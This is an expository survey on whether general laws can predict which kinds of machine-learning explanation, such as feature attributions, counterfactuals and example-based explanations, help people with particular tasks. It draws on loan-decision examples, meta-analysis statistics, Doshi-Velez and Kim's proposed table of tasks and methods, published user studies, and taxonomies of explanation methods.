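# General laws linking task properties to explanation properties in interpretable machine learning

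## Explanation methods, tasks and what a general law would say

Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to make models understandable to people. Some build models simple enough to read directly, such as short decision trees. Others leave the model as it is and apply an explanation method, a procedure that produces information about why the model gives its outputs. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, score each input by how much it contributed to a prediction. People use such methods to debug a model, decide whether to follow its recommendations, check it for discrimination, or find out why they were turned down.

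An explanation that helps with one of these jobs may not help with another. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts with the help of an AI system. Explanations reliably improved their decisions when they had to spot deceptive texts, but barely improved them when they had to classify sentiment. If differences like this follow general laws, someone who knows a task's features could predict which kind of explanation will be useful for it. It is still an open question whether such laws exist.

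### One loan model, two tasks

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict from a loan application whether the applicant will repay. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who might want an explanation of the prediction. A rejected applicant has to decide what to change before applying again, while a compliance officer has to decide whether the model relied on information the law prohibits it from using, such as gender.

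The model predicts repayment in both cases, but the person's task differs, and that is the task a law about explanations refers to. A label like "loan approval" identifies only what the model does and doesn't specify what the person has to find out.

A rejected loan applicant can work on only a few things at once, and a list of forty factors would make it hard to find the ones worth working on. US regulators take a similar view. Lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

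A list of only the top four reasons could badly mislead the officer. If gender was the ninth most influential factor, the list omits it, and the officer clears a model that used it. The officer needs an accurate list of every factor, however small, because a zero next to gender has to mean that gender made no difference. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April, makes it more important to know whether a model used gender. Under the rule, the federal ban on credit discrimination no longer covers neutral policies that merely have unequal effects. It still covers treating applicants differently because of their sex, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They also trace two purposes behind the letters that lenders send, which are to teach applicants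 where they fell short and to discourage discrimination by making lenders give their reasons. One letter therefore has to serve something like both tasks.

A short explanation can still leave out something the applicant needs to know. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations that language models write for people whom a rule system has turned down. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact bars admission. The explanation was true and brief but mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would have been rejected again because of the house. In six of the seven rule systems studied, for at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons, no single correct reason gave the person enough information to reverse the decision.

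### Three types of explanation

In an invented example, a model estimates a loan applicant's chance of repayment at 38%, against an average of 70% for all applicants. The bank lends at 50% or above, so it rejects the applicant.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a weight for its influence on the output. For this applicant, the weights might be −21 percentage points for credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), −9 for late payments, −5 for income, −1 for gender and +4 for length of credit history. SHAP produces such weights by treating the features as players in a cooperative game and crediting each with its average contribution. The weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output, here −32 points. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original near this applicant and uses the simple model's weights.

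A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would change the output, for example that the model would have approved the loan if utilisation had been 55% instead of 85%. An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the data, such as three earlier borrowers with nearly the same income and payment record, two of whom defaulted.

The counterfactual about utilisation answers the applicant's question but gives the officer no information about gender. The officer could ask for another counterfactual that changes only gender. But if gender is worth one point, the score moves from 38% to about 39%, the bank still refuses the loan, and the officer wrongly concludes that gender had no effect. The attribution shows that one point if it lists every feature. Similar cases might raise suspicion if a man with the same record got a loan, but two real applicants rarely differ only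 in gender.

Attributions often fail to show rejected loan applicants which feature to change to win approval. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested this on public lending data in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. On one dataset of 5,842 people, they trained a logistic regression model and took the four top-scoring features for each person it rejected. In 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations, none of these features could have reversed the decision if changed alone. The methods account for only some of these failures, because 22.2% of the rejected people could not have won approval by any change and another 36.8% would have had to change several features together. Even a perfect list of single features would not have helped these 59%. A single change would have worked for the other 41%, but SHAP identified one for only 22.7% of all rejected people.

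Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how a defensible attribution can mislead an applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A SHAP-family attribution splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each feature, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high utilisation would have lowered the score by the full 4.

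### Faithfulness, robustness and complexity

A study that finds LIME better than another method on one task doesn't show why it is better, so the next task requires another study. Nofshin and colleagues therefore argue for comparing explanation properties, which are measurable features that any method's output can have to varying degrees. If a task needs a certain property, any method that scores well on that property is a candidate, including methods not yet invented.

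Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. If switching the applicant's gender would change the score but the attribution gives gender a weight of zero, the attribution is unfaithful about gender. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Under a robust method, two applicants whose monthly incomes differ by ten dollars get nearly the same explanation. Complexity is how much information an explanation contains, and a sparse explanation contains little. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of such properties, defines complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires of a user, but the versions a computer can calculate measure the explanation's size.

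An explanation often cannot have all of these properties at once. Keeping only the two largest of the five weights above makes the explanation sparser but drops gender from it. If the model treats two nearly identical applicants differently, the explanation must change between them to be faithful but cannot change much if it is to be robust. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) therefore calls for methods that strike the balance each task requires.

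Experiments have to determine the right balance of properties, and intuition is a poor guide. Nofshin and colleagues suggested that the applicant may prefer a sparse explanation, but when they tested a what-if task like the applicant's, robustness was the property that mattered. Each property also has competing mathematical definitions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a law about faithfulness would have to specify the measure.

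### What a general law would say

A law has to predict usefulness, the measured improvement in task performance that the explanation causes. When a person is deciding with a model's help, the fair comparison is with AI-only support, in which the person sees the model's prediction without an explanation. Usefulness can be negative. In some experiments, explanations led to over-reliance, in which people follow the model's advice when it is wrong.

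A general law would be a relation between task characteristics and explanation properties that predicts how useful explanations are for tasks and methods not used to find it. The most ambitious claim of this kind would be a single ranking of methods for all tasks. A bank could then use the top-ranked method for both applicants and compliance officers. The loan example makes such a ranking hard to believe in, and so do experimental results. Nofshin and colleagues cite one study that found LIME best for counterfactual simulation, in which people answer what-if questions about a model, and another that found a method called Prototype better. A ranking for all tasks seems unattainable if the best method differs between two studies of nominally the same task.

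A more modest, conditional law would have the form "tasks with feature T need explanations with property P." One candidate is that tasks that depend on knowing whether the model used a particular input need faithful explanations. If this law held, a hospital checking whether its triage model uses patients' insurance status could choose a method for its measured faithfulness and expect it to beat a sparser, less faithful one, without running its own experiment. Nofshin and colleagues report a regularity of this form on three tasks. The main difficulty is that someone has to be able to recognise T before seeing any results. A law about "tasks that need detail" is empty if the only sign of such a task is that detail helped. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed discovering such features from a large table of tasks and methods.

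The weakest claim is a finding about one method on one task, for example that SHAP weights helped a group of loan officers anticipate one model's decisions. A practitioner can use it to predict what will happen with similar officers, a similar model and the same question, but not how SHAP weights would affect the rejected applicant.

Practitioners choose explanation methods with little help from any of these. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. About 53% had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Respondents named 16 techniques within feature attribution alone. The survey is small and may have attracted people who like these tools, but its results are consistent with a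 field in which nobody can look up the right method for a task.

### The statistics of combining studies

Evidence for a law has to come from many experiments, which use different scales to score people. Meta-analysis is a set of techniques for combining their results.

Suppose 100 people do a forward simulation task, in which each person predicts a loan model's output for 20 applications. The 50 who see an explanation get 14 right on average, the 50 who see none get 12.5, and the standard deviation in each group is 3. The standardised mean difference is the gap between the averages divided by that standard deviation, (14 − 12.5) / 3 = 0.5. Hedges' g, a version corrected for small samples, is slightly lower. A different 100 people would have produced a different figure, and the 95% confidence interval, here about 0.1 to 0.9, reflects this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment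 many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

Now add three more studies of the same size.

| Study | Person's task | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forward simulation | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| B | Forward simulation | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| C | Deciding on loans with AI advice | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| D | Deciding on loans with AI advice | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

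The pooled effect is an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. These four are equally precise, each with a standard error of about 0.2, so the pooled effect is the plain mean, 0.3.

None of the four studies found 0.3, however, and their results may differ by more than chance would explain. The usual statistic for checking this is Q, which *Comparison of commonly used methods in random effects meta-analysis* sets out. For each study, the squared distance from the pooled effect is divided by the squared standard error, and Q is the sum of the results. Here it is 0.26 / 0.04 = 6.5, whereas chance alone would produce 3 on average, one less than the number of studies. I² is the share of the total variation that goes beyond chance. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* gives the formula as (Q − 3) / Q for four studies, with negative values set to zero, which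 makes I² 54% here. Q is below the conventional threshold of 7.8, so chance remains a possible explanation, though the test has little power with so few studies.

I² does not measure the size of the differences between studies, a misreading that *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* warns against. If each study had ten times as many participants and found the same four effects, Q would rise to 65 and I² to 95%, although the effects would be no further apart. A prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study would lie, is more informative for someone with a new task. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend it as a way to present how much effects vary between studies. For these four studies, the interval extends below zero, where explanations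 do harm.

Task type may explain the spread in the table. The two forward-simulation studies average 0.55, the two decision studies average 0.05, and I² is zero within each pair. Task type is then a moderator, a study characteristic associated with larger or smaller effects. A conditional law would appear in a meta-analysis as a moderator, but finding a moderator does not establish the law, because nobody assigned studies to tasks at random. If A and B also happened to use simpler models, or students instead of loan officers, those differences could produce the same numbers even if the task had no effect.

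## The 2017 proposal for a table of tasks and methods

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), an early version of *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim described a systematic way to collect evidence for general laws. They imagined a table with a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would show how well people performed the task with that method. For example, one cell might record how well a very shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

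Filling every cell would be infeasible. But if tasks differ in only a few ways that matter, the filled cells could help predict the empty ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested doing this with matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict how someone will rate a film from other people's ratings.

### Predicting an empty cell

Matrix factorisation assigns each task and each method a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict an entry, it multiplies the task's first number by the method's first number, does the same with the second numbers and so on, and adds the products:

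entry ≈ task vector · method vector = t₁m₁ + t₂m₂ + …

Each position in the vectors is a hidden dimension. Nobody decides in advance what the dimensions mean. A computer finds the numbers that best reproduce the filled cells and uses them to predict the empty ones.

The invented table below shows each method's usefulness on each task, measured in percentage points of accuracy gained over AI-only support. Nobody has yet tested full attributions on the developer's task.

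| Person and task | Counterfactual | Two-feature attribution | Full attribution | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant, choosing what to change | 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Compliance officer, checking for use of gender | 4 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Loan officer, deciding whether to follow the model | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Developer, looking for faults in the model | 8 | 8 | ? | 6 |

Each of the developer's three scores is halfway between the applicant's and the compliance officer's. If the missing score follows the same pattern, it is (7 + 13) / 2 = 10, and a full attribution is the developer's best choice. Factorisation gives the same answer. One set of vectors that reproduces the table is (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 2) for the tasks from top to bottom, and (4, 0), (3, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 2) for the methods from left to right. The missing score is then (2 × 1) + (2 × 4) = 10.

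The numbers don't justify calling the first dimension ease of reading and the second completeness, because other vectors fit equally well. For example, the applicant could have (1, 0), the compliance officer (0, 1) and the developer (½, ½), with (7, 13) for the full attribution, and the prediction would still be 10. *Sloth* (2024), which fits hidden skills to language models' benchmark scores, has the same ambiguity and needs an extra step to find a version of the skills that people can interpret. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected interpreting the dimensions to be slow work, in which researchers guess why certain tasks or methods share a dimension and then check the guess.

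The number of dimensions determines whether one ranking of methods can hold for all tasks. With a single dimension, each task and each method has one number. If three methods have the numbers 4, 3 and 1, a task with the number 2 gives them scores of 8, 6 and 2, and a task with the number 3 gives them 12, 9 and 3. The order is the same for every task with a positive number, so tasks differ only in how much explanations help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* found such differences, but a single ranking would still be enough to choose a method. A second dimension allows the ranking to reverse. In the invented table, the counterfactual is the best method for the applicant and the worst for the compliance officer.

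Factorisation cannot estimate a vector for a task whose row is empty. With two dimensions, researchers would have to test at least two methods on a new task before they could predict the results of the others. To avoid even those tests, they would have to infer the task's vector from a description of the task, which requires knowing what the dimensions are.

### The dimensions they expected

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanations are needed because people cannot fully specify the problem they want a model to solve, which they called incompleteness. A bank can train a model to predict repayment, but it cannot write down everything it means by a fair decision, so it cannot simply optimise the model for fairness. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the specification left out.

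Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how far off a missile's estimated position is likely to be, but nobody can make such a calculation for a kind of discrimination that nobody thought to check for. Incompleteness also arises when nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail, or when a model optimises a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a clinical system might be tuned to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw no need for an explanation where errors have no serious consequences or long use has established trust. Their examples include sorting post by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions.

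They proposed four features that might make tasks alike in the explanations they need:

- Whether the person wants global or local understanding. A scientist may want the general patterns in a model, while a rejected applicant wants the reasons for one decision.
- Which part of the problem is incomplete, and how severely. Someone may be idly curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, or may want to check a specific list of dangerous situations.
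- How much time the person has. A doctor at the bedside needs to understand an explanation quickly, whereas someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.
- What the person already knows. Experts can group details into familiar concepts and may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know.

On the method side, they described explanations as built from cognitive chunks, the basic units a person has to take in. Explanations differ in five ways. The first is the form of the chunks, which may be raw features such as "late payments", broader concepts such as "neurological disorder", or whole example cases. The second is the number of chunks, and the third is whether rules or hierarchies organise them into larger units. The fourth is how chunks combine, including whether the relationship is monotone, so that more late payments always push the score in the same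 direction. The fifth is how the explanation handles uncertainty and randomness.

These were hypotheses, and the two lists do not pair up. Factorisation matches each task dimension with one method dimension, but the paper lists four task features and five method features. Researchers still have to find out which task features are related to which method features, for example whether people with little time need fewer chunks. One simple approach would be to score every task and method on these features and estimate a weight for each of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The model could then make predictions for a task whose row in the table is empty, and if the predictions held up, it would be a general law. This approach would also require a way to measure each feature, and Doshi-Velez and Kim offered no unit for features such as the severity of incompleteness.

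Later taxonomies refined the lists. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) instead proposed first establishing which factors are relevant to a task, then using them to guide the design of the explanation algorithm.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted experiments into three levels, which differ in realism and cost.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. It measures whether an explanation serves its purpose, such as finding more errors or reducing discrimination. "Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" recommended comparing a method with explanations that humans write for each other, which is a demanding baseline and a different one from AI-only support.

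Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplified tasks, so researchers can recruit members of the public. These tasks include forward simulation, choosing the better of two explanations, and counterfactual simulation, in which participants say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a calculated measure, such as the number of features in an explanation, as a proxy for quality instead of testing explanations with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate after earlier experiments with people had validated the measure.

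The table needs application-grounded results, but Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to test the hypothesised dimensions more cheaply at the human-grounded level, with simplified tasks. For example, researchers could vary the time limit in a simulated task and see which methods work best when time is short. This approach depends on the simplified task keeping what matters about the real one.

Even forward simulation, a standard simplified task, can be flawed. In the 2017 version, participants see the explanation of the prediction they have to guess. Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanations reveal the answer. LIME, for instance, displays a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore showed participants explanations for one set of cases and tested them on another. The two designs could produce very different entries for what looks like the same cell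 of the table.

### Assumptions behind the table

Factorisation is useful only if a few dimensions account for most of the differences between cells. If every task has unique requirements, the filled cells don't help predict the empty ones. The 2017 paper gave no evidence on this point, and only a reasonably large table could provide it.

The entries also have to be comparable. Converting a row from percentage points to dollars at a fixed rate is harmless in principle, because it only multiplies the task's vector by a constant. Recording raw accuracy instead of improvement is a bigger problem. If people without explanations get 50% of answers right on one task and 80% on another, that difference can add a dimension unrelated to explanations.

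No conversion helps when two reasonable measures of one task favour different methods. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases. With only the model's risk score, the analysts were right 82.2% of the time, and their errors cost the merchant 8.9% of the possible revenue. With LIME added, their accuracy was 83.2%, the highest of any condition, but the loss was also the highest, at 11.6%. They blocked fewer legitimate purchases but caught only 38.7% of the frauds, compared with 49.3% without an explanation. The researchers assumed that a missed fraud cost three times the value of the purchase and a wrongly blocked sale 0.8 times. The differences between LIME and the score alone were not statistically significant, so the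 study doesn't establish that LIME costs money, but it shows how a method can rank first on one measure and last on another.

The same experiment raises doubts about whether a cell has a stable value. It followed up *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) and used the same analysts, merchant and three explanation methods. In the first study, seeing the model's score made the analysts less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent. When Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true rate of 15%, let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and judged decisions by revenue, the benefit of explanations disappeared. Average decision time rose from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67, and explanations made of randomly chosen features did about as well as real ones. The three analysts saw the conditions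 in sequence, so practice may have affected the results. Still, someone building the table would have to either put both studies in the same row, which makes the entry unstable, or make rows so specific that the table becomes enormous.

Entries may also depend on who the users are. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a survey on image recognition in which people with experience of explanation methods had a stronger preference for ProtoPNet, while those without it preferred another method, ACE. The survey measured preference, not usefulness, but it suggests that a column's ranking could change with the audience.

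Even the table's columns, the methods, are hard to define. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods for explaining image classifiers in experiments with nearly 1,000 people. One of them, ProtoTree, is a decision tree with 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers asked participants to make only the last two decisions themselves. They also hid most of the technical detail in the explanations from ProtoPNet, another of the four. These changes made the tasks manageable for lay participants, but the results apply to the simplified versions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) objected that such adjustments make comparisons unfair, because a method's complexity helps determine whether it is useful. That seems right for a table meant to guide the choice of existing methods, since a bank would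 get the full version.

### The cost of filling it

A model with two hidden dimensions describes a table of 20 tasks and 10 methods with 60 numbers, two for each task and two for each method. Four of these are redundant because different sets of vectors can give identical predictions, as in the loan example. That leaves 56 free numbers to estimate from up to 200 cells, each of which needs a user study.

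With perfect measurements, 56 well-placed cells could be enough. Each row and column would need at least two filled cells, since one result cannot determine two numbers. Real measurements contain error, so more cells are needed. Completion techniques have improved, but they perform best on tables much larger than this. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a neural network from which the hidden row vectors could be recovered almost perfectly with 40% of the entries visible. The tables were artificial and had 64 rows and 64 columns per hidden dimension, so one with two hidden dimensions would have 128 rows and 128 columns.

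Experiments could fill all 200 cells of the table cheaply. Colin and colleagues used about 30 online participants per condition and put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at $50. At that rate, the whole table would take 6,000 participants and $10,000. But 30 people per cell give only rough estimates, and the study's participants were members of the public doing simplified tasks.

In the fraud study, each explanation method required 500 decisions at about a minute each, or eight to nine hours of professional time. At that rate, a 200-cell version of the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted would take more than 1,600 hours from specialists in up to 20 fields, not counting the time needed to recruit them and build realistic tasks.

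Existing research can fill little of the gap. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainability, of which only 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Those studies also do not form a planned sample of tasks. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, notes that researchers often start with a feature they want to test and then choose a task ad hoc. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), very few studies describe their tasks in the categories that data-analysis researchers already share, which makes it hard to tell whether two studies belong in the same row. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) found that surveys of methods mostly group them by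 technique, such as gradients or attention, and seldom by the problems they suit.

Choosing rows carefully could reduce the number of experiments. In psychology, Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, wanted one theory of how people predict sequences but could not test every possible sequence task. They searched for the tasks most likely to produce new kinds of behaviour, which worked significantly better than choosing tasks at random. Their tasks all come from one mathematical family, so a computer can generate new ones. Nobody has a comparable way to generate tasks like checking a loan model for discrimination.

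### The nearest attempts

Nobody appears to have built the table as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, with many real tasks and human performance in every cell. Benchmarks that use computed scores are easier to produce, but they don't measure human performance. Several experiments have produced small tables of human results.

Colin and colleagues came closest. They used three scenarios to test six methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. In one, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and participants had to discover this bias. In another, it separated two families of leaves by details that non-experts would not usually notice. The third involved two species of fox that the classifier often confused. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on new images without explanations. A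 score of 1 in the table means participants did no better than people who had trained without explanations.

| Scenario | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Foxes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

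Grad-CAM was clearly the most helpful for detecting the background bias, where Saliency did little. On the leaves, Saliency tied for first, but its lead over Grad-CAM was only 0.03, which could easily be chance. No method helped with the foxes. These results show that usefulness varies between scenarios, but are weaker evidence that the ranking of methods reverses. Participants also had the same task in every row, predicting the model's output, although the images and models changed.

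The researchers looked for a feature that would explain the pattern. A standard measure of faithfulness did not predict usefulness, but the visual similarity of the two classes in the highlighted regions predicted it better. If two foxes differ in the shape of their ears, a heatmap can highlight the ears without showing how they differ. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this explanation and concludes that people may need information beyond heatmaps. The idea is attractive as a conditional law because a computer can measure the similarity before anyone runs a user study. So far the evidence comes from only three sets of images, which differ in many other ways that could explain the failure on foxes.

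*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) provides better evidence of a reversal. In the study, 320 lay participants judged whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. All of them saw the label and the model's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images.

| Images | No explanation | Grad-CAM | Extremal Perturbation | Main-object heatmap | Three similar images |
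|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 72.4% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 72.1% | 76.1% |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% | 60.6% | 56.7% | 61.7% | 57.2% |

The main-object heatmap highlights the most prominent object and ignores the classifier. Similar images were significantly better than this heatmap on the general collection and significantly worse on dog breeds. A single positive dimension cannot produce that reversal. The general result may hold for experts too, since 11 AI specialists also found similar images more useful than Grad-CAM. But the researchers had altered some of the images to fool the classifier. Both rows also involve the same question again.

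Hase and Bansal did vary the task, testing five methods on forward and counterfactual simulation with film reviews and census records. LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the census records but only 1.0 on the reviews. A method called Prototype, which compares a case with a typical example, raised it by 9.5 points on counterfactual simulation and lowered it by 2.6 on forward simulation. But only 32 students took part, and most margins of error were between 8 and 12 points. The two Prototype results differ by about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 25 if they are treated as independent. The results therefore suggest, but do not establish, that the best method depends on the task.

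None of these tables is large enough to show whether two dimensions are enough. Two dimensions fit any two-row table perfectly. The table from Colin and colleagues has three rows and six methods, so a two-dimensional model would use 14 free numbers to fit 18 cells, and a good fit would be weak evidence. A proper test would need more rows, with some cells held back to check the predictions.

Recent studies have covered more settings but have not filled in a larger table of tasks and methods. *CoAX* (2026) recruited 335 people and used three datasets, but all participants did forward simulation, and the study was not designed to compare types of explanation directly. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) covered seven applications, from credit risk to product defects, and five kinds of explanation. It used only one kind for each application, so it did not compare methods on the same application,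 and it measured perceived understanding and trust instead of performance.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had also called for open repositories of real tasks, linked to experts willing to test methods on them. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) partly meets this call with an open framework for running comparable experiments and a preregistered benchmark study. The study recruited lay people to make it easy to repeat, and its $2,000 budget limited the number of datasets. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz and colleagues still list the design of "gold standard" datasets and benchmarks among the field's open problems.

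## Taxonomies of methods, properties and tasks

A general law needs variables that different researchers would measure in the same way. If one team classifies a task as "debugging" and another classifies the same task as "auditing", nobody can combine their results or tell which prediction applies to a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested some variables in 2017 but left open how to measure them.

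Taxonomies, which sort things into named classes, might fill this gap. According to *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026), some taxonomies classify explanation methods, others classify the explanations that systems provide, and a smaller group classifies what users need explained. To support a law, the classes must be clear enough for other researchers to apply consistently, and tasks or methods in the same class must give similar results when people use them.

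### How taxonomies divide methods

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 70 surveys and merged their terms into one taxonomy. Its three main branches cover the definition of the problem, the traits of the method and the metrics for evaluating the result. Several distinctions between methods recur throughout the literature:

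- A post-hoc method explains a finished model, whereas a directly readable model needs none.
- Model-agnostic methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. Model-specific methods need access to its internal workings.
- Local explanations cover one prediction or a group of similar ones, and global explanations cover the whole model.
- The output may be a set of rules, a heatmap, feature weights or examples.

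Much of the work was matching synonyms. Some papers call model-agnostic methods "pedagogical" or "black-box", and the trait itself is called portability, translucency or transferability.

Most of these distinctions are easy to check, and in that respect they make good variables. They also help narrow the choice of method. For example, a bank that can query a vendor's model but cannot see inside it can rule out every model-specific method.

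These classes are much less help in predicting usefulness, because methods in the same class can differ in ways that matter to someone choosing between them. LIME and SHAP are post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, and both give each feature a weight, so they fall into the same class on all four distinctions. On the lending data from Cheon and colleagues, however, LIME failed more often than SHAP to identify a feature that could reverse the decision on its own. Similarly, the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested all highlight parts of a single image, but Grad-CAM helped people far more than Saliency did on the husky task.

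The taxonomy also doesn't include the task of the person using the explanation. By "task", Schwalbe and Finzel mean what the model does, such as classifying images or grouping similar cases. They don't analyze use cases, but they offer their list of method traits as groundwork for that analysis. The rejected loan applicant and the compliance officer would have the same task entry because they want explanations of the same model.

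### Technical objectives and use cases

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out to connect methods with their uses. They sort methods by technical objective, the kind of question about a model that a method is used to answer. There are eight objectives, because each of four kinds of question can be local or global.

| Objective | Question | Details left open | Typical metric |
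|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much does each feature affect the prediction? | Meaning of "importance", baseline for comparison | Change in the prediction when features change |
| Counterfactual | Which low-cost change would give the desired prediction? | Measure of cost | How often the change works |
| Approximation | Which simple function imitates the model in some region? | Region, type of function | Match between the function and the model |
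| Sample importance | Which training examples influenced the prediction? | Varies by method | Success at finding corrupted training data |

The other side of the taxonomy covers the goals people give for wanting explanations, such as debugging a model, building trust, advising rejected applicants or making scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that these goals are too broad to test, because each includes several technical problems in many settings. They want researchers to define a target use case, which is a specific fact about the model that someone needs to learn, stated precisely enough to measure success.

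Their diagram has a cloud between the objectives and the use cases to represent the lack of established links. They hope researchers will gradually replace the cloud with tested connections, as medicine has done for its diagnostic tools. Doctors use an X-ray to find a fracture and a heart monitor to find an irregular rhythm, although neither lets them "understand" a patient's health in general.

A method's class can also depend on how people read its output. SHAP is a feature attribution method, but users may treat its weights as the slopes of a simple approximation. In the invented loan example, credit utilisation had a weight of −21 percentage points. Someone reading that as a slope might expect halving utilisation to recover about half of the 21 points, but SHAP doesn't guarantee this. Chen and colleagues call such reuse cross-cluster adaptation and say it is common. This reuse complicates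 any law about types of explanation, because researchers in two studies could use the same method but ask people to read its output in different ways.

### From "debug the model" to a testable question

Chen and colleagues propose a workflow of problem definition, method selection and method evaluation. They illustrate it with a hypothetical data scientist who wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs.

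The researchers and the data scientist first have to agree on what counts as a bug, because the term "debugging" doesn't specify it. The data scientist suspects that the model recognises tennis rackets partly by the people holding them. This would be a spurious correlation, in which a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany the object. The team then narrows the use case to spurious correlations between objects that often appear together, because with few examples containing both objects it is harder to tell whether the output depends on one of them.

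Before selecting a method, the team should check that simpler diagnostics are inadequate. It then looks for earlier results on the same use case. In this example it finds none, so it has to rely on judgement. It rejects approximation methods because a simple function is unlikely to imitate an image model well as individual pixels vary. It decides that feature attribution would suit the problem because a heatmap could show whether the model relies on the racket or the person.

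The team's new counterfactual method finds the image patches that would have to change for the model to stop detecting a racket. The team displays these patches as a heatmap, assuming that the patches that change most are also the most important. The team also produces Grad-CAM heatmaps for comparison.

The team starts with faithfulness, checking each method against the notion of importance that the method itself uses. This is only a first check, because a heatmap can describe the model accurately without helping anyone find the bug.

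To test how useful the heatmaps are, the team builds some datasets in which two objects are artificially correlated and others in which they are not, so that it can verify which models learned to rely on the wrong object. A computer scores how strongly each heatmap highlights that object, and the team checks whether high scores coincide with faulty models. Data scientists then use the heatmaps to identify the faulty models, and the team counts how often they are right.

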